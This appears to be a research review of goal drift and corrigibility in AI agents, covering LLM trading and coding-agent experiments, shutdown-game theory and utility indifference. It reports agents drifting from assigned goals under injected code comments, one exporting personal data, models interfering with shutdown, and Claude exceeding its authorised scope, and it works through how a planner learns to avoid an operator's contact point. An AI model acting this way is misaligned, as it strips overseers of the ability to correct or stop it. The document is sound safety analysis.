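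Newer models resist the original pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran GPT-4o mini and seven newer models or variants from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba through the same kind of simulation, using ten random variations. They scored the portfolio as it stood at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in right stocks − money in wrong stocks) / total budget

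A fund with 70% in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. Over 30 steps of pressure towards lower emissions, every model except GPT-4o mini kept a score of essentially zero.

Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. The system prompt still gave the right goal, but the record of earlier steps showed the agent ignoring it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. When the inherited record included a temporary goal lasting 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones.

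The takeover under pressure used a single drifted run, so a different record might have produced different scores. The setting mattered too. In a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered from the inherited drift, and only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than running a fund. Many people would object to putting insured patients first, but the scores measure only departure from an instruction, whether or not the instruction was good.

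Developers train models to rank the system prompt above messages from users. Menon and colleagues tested this by putting one goal in the system prompt and a contradictory one in the user's message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, although it was among the models most likely to inherit drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user, yet they reliably switched to the new goal when the experimenters rewrote the system prompt's goal halfway through a run. How consistently a model favored the system prompt over the user was therefore a poor guide to whether it would drift, at least among these few models.

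Training can also pull against an assigned goal. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a system prompt rule that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security. Each agent worked through 12 programming tasks, and in half of the experiments, comments in the code contained arguments against the rule. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 on three pairs of values, favouring each value in turn, and ran every experiment ten times, for a total of 360 runs.

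GPT-5 mini drifted most. Under pressure to put security before efficiency, it broke its rule in every run by the ninth task. Under pressure to protect privacy, it went from never breaking its rule to breaking it nearly all the time. Haiku 4.5 rarely broke a rule without pressure, but it also did so in response to comments about privacy and about passwords in the code. Both models almost always kept rules that favoured privacy or security. In one case, Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy instead, exporting personal data after comments praised its usefulness.

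Some of this behaviour is defensible. One comment claimed that auditors had found a critical breach of privacy law, and a careful employee would at least stop and ask about it. But the agents could not verify the comments, which anyone able to edit the code could have written. Saebo and colleagues also acknowledge that the rules were somewhat contrived to force a choice that a program could score.

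### Why the classical bounds do not carry over directly

A symbolic agent stores its goals in a list. If it changes a goal, the list changes, and a program can compare the new entry with the old one. All the classical bounds that control changes of goal rely on this. A language-model agent can have such a list too, but the list need not determine what the agent does. Its next action is more like

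action = M(p, h, θ)

where p is the prompt that states the goal, h is everything else in the context, and θ is the set of numerical parameters fixed by training. In Menon and colleagues' takeovers, p stayed correct while h pulled the agent away from it. In Saebo and colleagues' experiments, comments in h appealed to preferences that training had left in θ. A program watching p for unauthorised changes would have reported nothing wrong in either study. There would have been no change for an operator to approve, no request withdrawn, and no transformation to compare with a list.

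*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a literature survey that most current systems respond to prompts without maintaining stable goals across interactions, and that their memory remains largely outside the model. This is a broad generalisation, and GPT-5.1's steadiness in the trading simulation shows that a model can behave as if its goal were stable. Even so, nobody can inspect GPT-5.1 and read its goal directly.

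Asking an agent for its goal helps only somewhat in detecting drift. In Arike and colleagues' study, agents that drifted more were also more likely to describe the wrong goal when asked. But several agents in Menon and colleagues' study identified the right goal and still kept the wrong stocks.

Designers could store the goal in a separate program and copy it into each new context, but whether that works may depend on the kind of drift. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In commitment drift, the intention is missing from later contexts. In binding drift, the intention and its object are both present, but the model loses the connection between them. Copying the goal might supply a missing intention but would not necessarily restore a lost connection.

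Limits on actions carry over best, because a program outside the model can enforce them without information about the model's goal. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports that software can also check an agent's changes of goal against a finite task that is set out in a structured form and approved by one person. In other settings, the designer has only rules about particular actions. A ban on buying high-emission stocks would have prevented some of the drift in the trading simulation, but not the most common kind, which was failing to sell them. To prevent that, someone would have to write a rule requiring the sale, which would restate the goal in a form that a program could check.

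## Do these bounds make an agent corrigible?

An operator who notices that an agent's goals have drifted can still put things right, provided that the agent accepts correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four conditions for such an agent:

1. It tolerates people's attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
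3. It repairs safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it when it modifies itself or creates other agents, and any agent it creates is corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues had in mind future systems that match or surpass human intelligence, but the conditions also make sense for a survey vehicle.

### The bounds against the conditions

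Most of the classical bounds limit how an agent may change its own goals, but they don't ensure that other people can change them, as corrigibility requires. A bound can therefore work perfectly and still leave the operator unable to correct the agent.

A rule that a truck must ask before abandoning its survey doesn't oblige it to abandon the survey when told to. Under the rule that only the requester can withdraw a goal, the truck must abandon the survey if the person who requested it says so, but not if anyone else does. A hierarchy works if the operator's orders outrank everything else the agent pursues, but it makes the top level harder to correct. Yang's agents have a safety constitution that never changes, so a mistake in it would be permanent. If a program checks every change of goal against a list of permitted changes, it will also block an operator who wants to make an unlisted change,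 such as turning a delivery into a rescue, unless the designers exempt the operator.

None of the bounds deals with deception. Requiring approval gives an agent more to gain from deception, because a misleading request may be approved when an honest one would not be. An agent that can only send a fixed form has little room to mislead, but a language-model agent writes its own requests.

Fixed constraints go some way towards the condition about safety measures. In Weld and Etzioni's notation, a designer could write

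dont-disturb(the operator can stop the vehicle)

and the vehicle could then never disable its own radio. But the constraint makes the vehicle responsible only for damage it does itself. If a wave breaks the antenna, the vehicle may carry on without repairing or reporting it. A health check on the radio link, with surfacing as the fallback, would fill that gap.

The rule about requesters causes a problem when a vehicle uses a helper. If a vehicle asks a second vehicle to survey half the region, the first vehicle is the requester, so the operator can't cancel the second vehicle's survey directly. The operator has to rely on the first vehicle to pass on the cancellation, which the rule doesn't require it to do.

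A designer could patch each of these holes with another rule, but Soares and colleagues doubt that this would work on a capable agent that has a reason to avoid correction. If the designers penalise deception, the agent gains by looking for ways to influence people that their definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare such a patch to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. A hard constraint is stricter than a penalty, but a planner still searches for plans that satisfy the constraint's wording. So it matters a great deal whether the agent has a reason to avoid correction.

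### Why an agent might protect its goals

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend, among other things, to preserve their goals unless somebody explicitly counteracts this. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. It plays no more chess once somebody turns it off, so being turned off is a very bad outcome by its own standards. A change of goal is bad for a similar reason. If a malicious agent gave a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, the book-loving agent would spend its future working against everything it now values.

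Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might adopt a goal of retaliating even when doing so harms itself, in order to deter attackers. It might delete part of a goal that takes up too much memory, or it might have a goal that refers to its own stored goal. He considers the last two unlikely.

The argument applies only to agents that evaluate changes of goal in a particular way, as Everitt, Filan and colleagues showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They compared three kinds of agent that can rewrite their own utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is:

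| Agent | How it evaluates a change of goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | by the goal it will have afterwards | it adopts a goal that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | without foreseeing that the change will alter its later actions | it is indifferent, and may change its goal by accident |
| Realistic | by its present goal, foreseeing its later actions | it keeps its goal |

In their example, a chess program discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score. A hedonistic program makes the change at once, but a realistic program doesn't, because with the new function its future self would have no reason to win at chess.

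Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only changes that are harmless by the standard of its original goal. They also argue that it will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified goal, but they do not prove this, because in their model only the agent can change its goal.

MIDCA's monitoring layer, which wants only that the planner should have an achievable goal, comes close to choosing as a hedonistic agent does.

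### Agents that do not foresee correction

Most classical agents don't evaluate changes of goal by their consequences, which is the best argument that they are safe to correct. When ARTUE, the simulated ship, replaced its delivery with a rescue, it followed a rule without evaluating whether the rescue would be good for the delivery. The function β, which returns the next goal, is outside the planner, and the planner works towards whatever goal it receives. The agent therefore handles a new command from the operator like any other input.

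These planners also have no model of the operator's power to correct them. They represent things like positions, fuel and other ships, but not the withdrawal of a goal, so they can't rank a plan higher for avoiding it. Soares and colleagues agree that it is straightforward to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button. They think problems begin only when an agent can consider options such as disabling the shutdown code or talking people out of pressing the button.

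*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists ignorance of this kind as one of three approaches to corrigibility, along with indifference and uncertainty. For example, an agent that uses Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, behaves as if it will always act optimally, so it effectively disregards the possibility that somebody will change its software.

An agent that can't represent withdrawal has no motive to resist it, but this ignorance doesn't give the agent a motive to stay correctable. Such a vehicle might leave radio range to take a slightly shorter route. The ignorance can also end without anyone intending it. Suppose engineers let a vehicle learn from past mission records so that it can predict delays. If the records show that missions often end just after a vehicle passes a certain buoy, it may learn to predict those endings too, even without understanding what an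 operator is.

### A plan that avoids the operator

An invented example shows the effect such a prediction can have. A vehicle has a goal worth 10 units of utility and two plans for achieving it. It loses 4 units under Plan A, which passes a contact point where the operator withdraws the goal with probability 0.3. It loses 5 units under Plan B, which skips the contact point. The vehicle loses the full amount even if the operator withdraws the goal.

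A planner that can't represent withdrawal values the plans like this:

A = 10 − 4 = 6

B = 10 − 5 = 5

It chooses A and passes the contact point. A planner that predicts withdrawal gets a different result for A:

A = 0.7 × 10 − 4 = 3

B = 10 − 5 = 5

The vehicle chooses B, and the operator loses the chance to withdraw the goal. The vehicle has made a better prediction and treated the operator as an obstacle, as it would a storm on the route. It does this without anyone having given it a desire to survive or escape control.

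If the goal is worth V, the chance of withdrawal is p and the detour costs d, the vehicle skips the contact point whenever

p × V > d

In this example, the vehicle will avoid the operator whenever the chance of withdrawal is above 10%. The more valuable the goal, the further the vehicle will go to do so.

None of the bounds on changing goals would stop this, because the goal never changes. The vehicle makes no transformation that would need approval or that a program could check against a list. If the operator's goal is at the top of a hierarchy, the vehicle is still pursuing it. The rule about requesters doesn't help either, since the cancellation never arrives. A fixed constraint requiring the vehicle to pass the contact point would work, but somebody would have to think of it before the mission.

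### Compensating the agent

One response is to give the vehicle a compensating reward when the operator withdraws its goal, but a fixed reward is hard to set. If the vehicle receives c for a withdrawn goal, plan A is worth 3 + 0.3c, so it beats plan B only if c is more than about 6.7. But if c is above 10, the vehicle does better when the operator withdraws the goal, and it might behave alarmingly at the contact point to make that happen.

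Soares and colleagues examine a method called utility indifference, based on work by Stuart Armstrong, which calculates the adjustment to the agent's utility separately for each action. They apply it to an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, neither prevent nor cause a press, make sure any agents it builds also obey, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

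Let U_N be the agent's normal utility and U_S a utility that rewards shutting down. The combined utility is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f if somebody does

f = E(U_N, given no press) − E(U_S, given a press)

where E means the expected value for the action in question. In the contact-point example, plan A is worth 10 − 4 = 6 if the operator leaves the goal in place. If the operator withdraws it, the vehicle has spent 4 and gained nothing, so f = 6 − (−4) = 10. Plan A is now worth

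0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−4 + 10) = 6

and the vehicle chooses it over plan B, which is still worth 5.

The planner without any notion of withdrawal gave plan A this same value. Soares and colleagues prove in general that, until the agent sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts as if nobody will. It can predict correction, but the prediction no longer affects its choices. It does shut down once somebody presses the button.

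But this leaves the agent with no reason to keep itself correctable. If plan B's penalty were 3.9 instead of 5, the plan would be worth 6.1, and the vehicle would skip the contact point to gain 0.1. Soares and colleagues find the same fault in an agent that writes software for heavy machinery. It won't accept any inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command, so it fails the condition about creating other agents. By the same reasoning, it won't make any effort to repair its own shutdown button.

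A stranger fault is that the agent can gain by getting someone or something to press the button after bad news. In Soares and colleagues' example, an agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected utility is 5. But it can also build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the compensation makes a press worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though doing so doesn't make heads more likely.

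Soares and colleagues think that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. They consider the machinery problem harder, since it seems to come from the compensation itself. Armstrong's version avoids that problem but makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. Any version also needs a definition of shutting down. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it let go of its cranes at once, but if it has to make everything safe first, it may need to stay active for days.

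### Giving the agent doubts about its goal

The planner that chose plan B questionably assumed that the goal would be worth 10 even if the operator withdrew it. Operators usually have a reason for withdrawing a goal. If the operator withdraws the survey because the convoy is no longer coming, finishing it is worth nothing.

Let x be the value of finishing the survey in the cases where the operator would withdraw it. Plan A is still worth 3, but plan B is worth

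0.7 × 10 + 0.3x − 5 = 2 + 0.3x

If withdrawals are random, x is 10 and plan B is worth 5, as before. If the operator withdraws only worthless goals, x is 0 and plan B is worth 2. The vehicle then prefers to pass the contact point, even without compensation, because the operator might stop it from pursuing a worthless goal.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a general model. A robot wants to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what the human values. It can take an action at once, propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off, or switch itself off. The action is worth U to the human and switching off is worth 0. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents the robot's uncertainty as an opening move by Nature, which draws U from a probability distribution.

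If the human permits the action exactly when U is positive, proposing it is never worse than the alternatives. The robot's gain from proposing it is the smaller of two amounts:

E(U, given U > 0) × P(U > 0)

E(−U, given U < 0) × P(U < 0)

Both are positive as long as the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that if the robot treats the human's decision as pure chance, proposing the action is never better than the best alternative and is usually worse.

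The result weakens when people make mistakes. Suppose continuing a mission gains the operator 10 if the goal is still good and loses 10 if it isn't. The vehicle thinks the goal is good with probability q, and the operator gives the wrong answer with probability e. Then

continue without asking: 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

ask: 10q(1 − e) − 10(1 − q)e = 10q − 10e

Asking is better than continuing only if the operator's error rate, e, is less than 1 − q, where q is the vehicle's confidence in its goal. A vehicle that is 70% sure of its goal will defer to an operator who is wrong less than 30% of the time, but one that is 99% sure will defer only if the operator is wrong less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off in a subtler model, in which people err less when more is at stake. In that model, a robot that is certain what the human wants defers only to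 a perfectly rational human.

An agent should sometimes ignore a human's attempt to switch it off. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the car is right to ignore the toddler only if its confidence in its own judgment is justified, and an agent with a faulty model of human preferences may be just as confident.

Carey (2017) makes this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL is a broader framework in which an agent learns what a person wants by interacting with them. Carey gives scenarios in which a programming error in the agent's model of possible rewards removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. For instance, a designer might leave out the possibility that the operator no longer wants the survey, and the vehicle then could not learn this from a withdrawal. Carey argues for systems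 whose obedience depends on less being correct, such as one small module that engineers have verified.

Soares and colleagues raised a similar problem before the off-switch game existed. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and might study people to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubts about the instruction itself.

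Later work has made the conditions more precise. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. The paper also gives conditions that together ensure that a CIRL agent responds properly to shutdown requests, including that the agent knows everything the human has observed and that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. An underwater vehicle rarely meets the condition about observations, since operators often withdraw a goal because they have learned something the vehicle doesn't know.

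*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a robot that uses machine learning to estimate what a human wants from the preferences the human communicates. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot must be uncertain about what the human wants to leave the switch alone, and even that may not be enough. A learned model that gives only a best guess, with no measure of uncertainty, doesn't meet this condition. The analysis covers only a single exchange, but an operator and a vehicle may interact for years.

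### Putting obedience first

A proposal from 2026 gives obedience its own place in the agent's objective. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that no single reward can satisfy all of the shutdown requirements in every setting, and combines five separate terms instead:

1. waiting for a human's approval before acting
2. keeping the off switch as usable as it would be if the agent did nothing
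3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing the task

The weights are far enough apart that the weighted sum works like strict priority, so no gain on the task can make up for disobedience. M-ARTUE also added up weighted terms, but its other desires could outweigh the operator's goals.

Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the best policy always waits for approval when it can. This guarantee is clear, but waiting defeats much of the purpose of goal reasoning, because a vehicle that needs approval for every action is of little use when it is out of contact for weeks.

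The theorem for a series of decisions allows for errors in what the agent has learned, but its assumptions are very restrictive. Let γ be the discount factor, which is how much the agent values the next step relative to the present one. Three safety margins must each exceed

2Bγ / (1 − γ)

where B is the sum of the first four weights plus the most that the task can contribute. One of the margins can't be larger than the fourth weight, and B is more than four times that weight. It follows that γ must be below 1/9. The theorem therefore covers only agents that care very little about what happens after the current step, and a vehicle on a two-week survey can't be one of them. Even for γ = 0.1 and ten steps, the bound on the chance of failure multiplies the agent's errors by more than a billion, before dividing them by the safety margins.

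Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every agent an attacker might have altered, whether it will ever break these rules, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Nayebi doesn't claim to offer a ready-made solution for language models, and shows that an agent can be corrigible and still leave people worse off.

### Agents that may refuse

Some goal-reasoning researchers want their agents to be less obedient. Aha has argued for agents that can object to a command or refuse it, and his group has given several reasons for building such "rebel agents":

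- The agent may have information that the operator lacks and that calls for immediate action.
- The command may conflict with a moral model that designers have built into the agent.
- The agent may judge that the task doesn't suit its abilities.
- A team may make better decisions if its members don't all agree.
- A character in a training simulation may be unconvincing if it does whatever it is told.

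The group planned to study agents that explain their refusals, ask the operator for reasons, and negotiate. It also suggested that a well-founded refusal could increase an operator's trust.

Whether refusing an order conflicts with corrigibility depends on what the agent refuses. A vehicle that declines to enter a minefield is still under control if it stops when told to. If it refuses to stop, the operator loses the last means of correcting it. Some orders can be hard to classify, such as an order to come home through a busy shipping lane, which is both a correction and a dangerous task.

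For disagreements about facts, a designer could let the vehicle refuse once and explain, then obey if the operator insists, since the operator may already know about the ships or know that they have gone. This doesn't work for moral objections. If the agent gives way whenever its operator insists, it can't protect anyone from an operator with bad intentions. But if it never gives way, no one can correct it when its moral model is wrong. The designer has to decide which danger is greater, and the answer may differ between a weapon and a survey vehicle.

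### Do language models accept correction?

Ignorance of shutdown can be a safeguard in a classical planner but not in a language model, whose training text contains many accounts of people switching machines off and of machines trying to prevent it. The model's behaviour therefore has to be tested.

The results are mixed. In the trading simulations, some models reliably switched goals when the experimenters rewrote the system prompt. But Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, found that several leading models of the time sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Some did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown. How often this happened depended heavily on the wording, so the interference is weak evidence of any settled wish to survive. The contact-point example suggests a simpler explanation, that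 the models may have interfered because an agent can't finish its task once it is switched off.

A model may also exceed its authorised scope, meaning the systems and actions people have permitted it to use. Claude did this at Anthropic when it tried to use full administrative control to set up read-only access to billing records, though this single case doesn't show how common such behaviour is. Exceeding scope differs from resisting shutdown, since a model can go beyond its task and still stop as soon as someone tells it to. But a model that uses systems without permission may also reach the ones people rely on to stop it.
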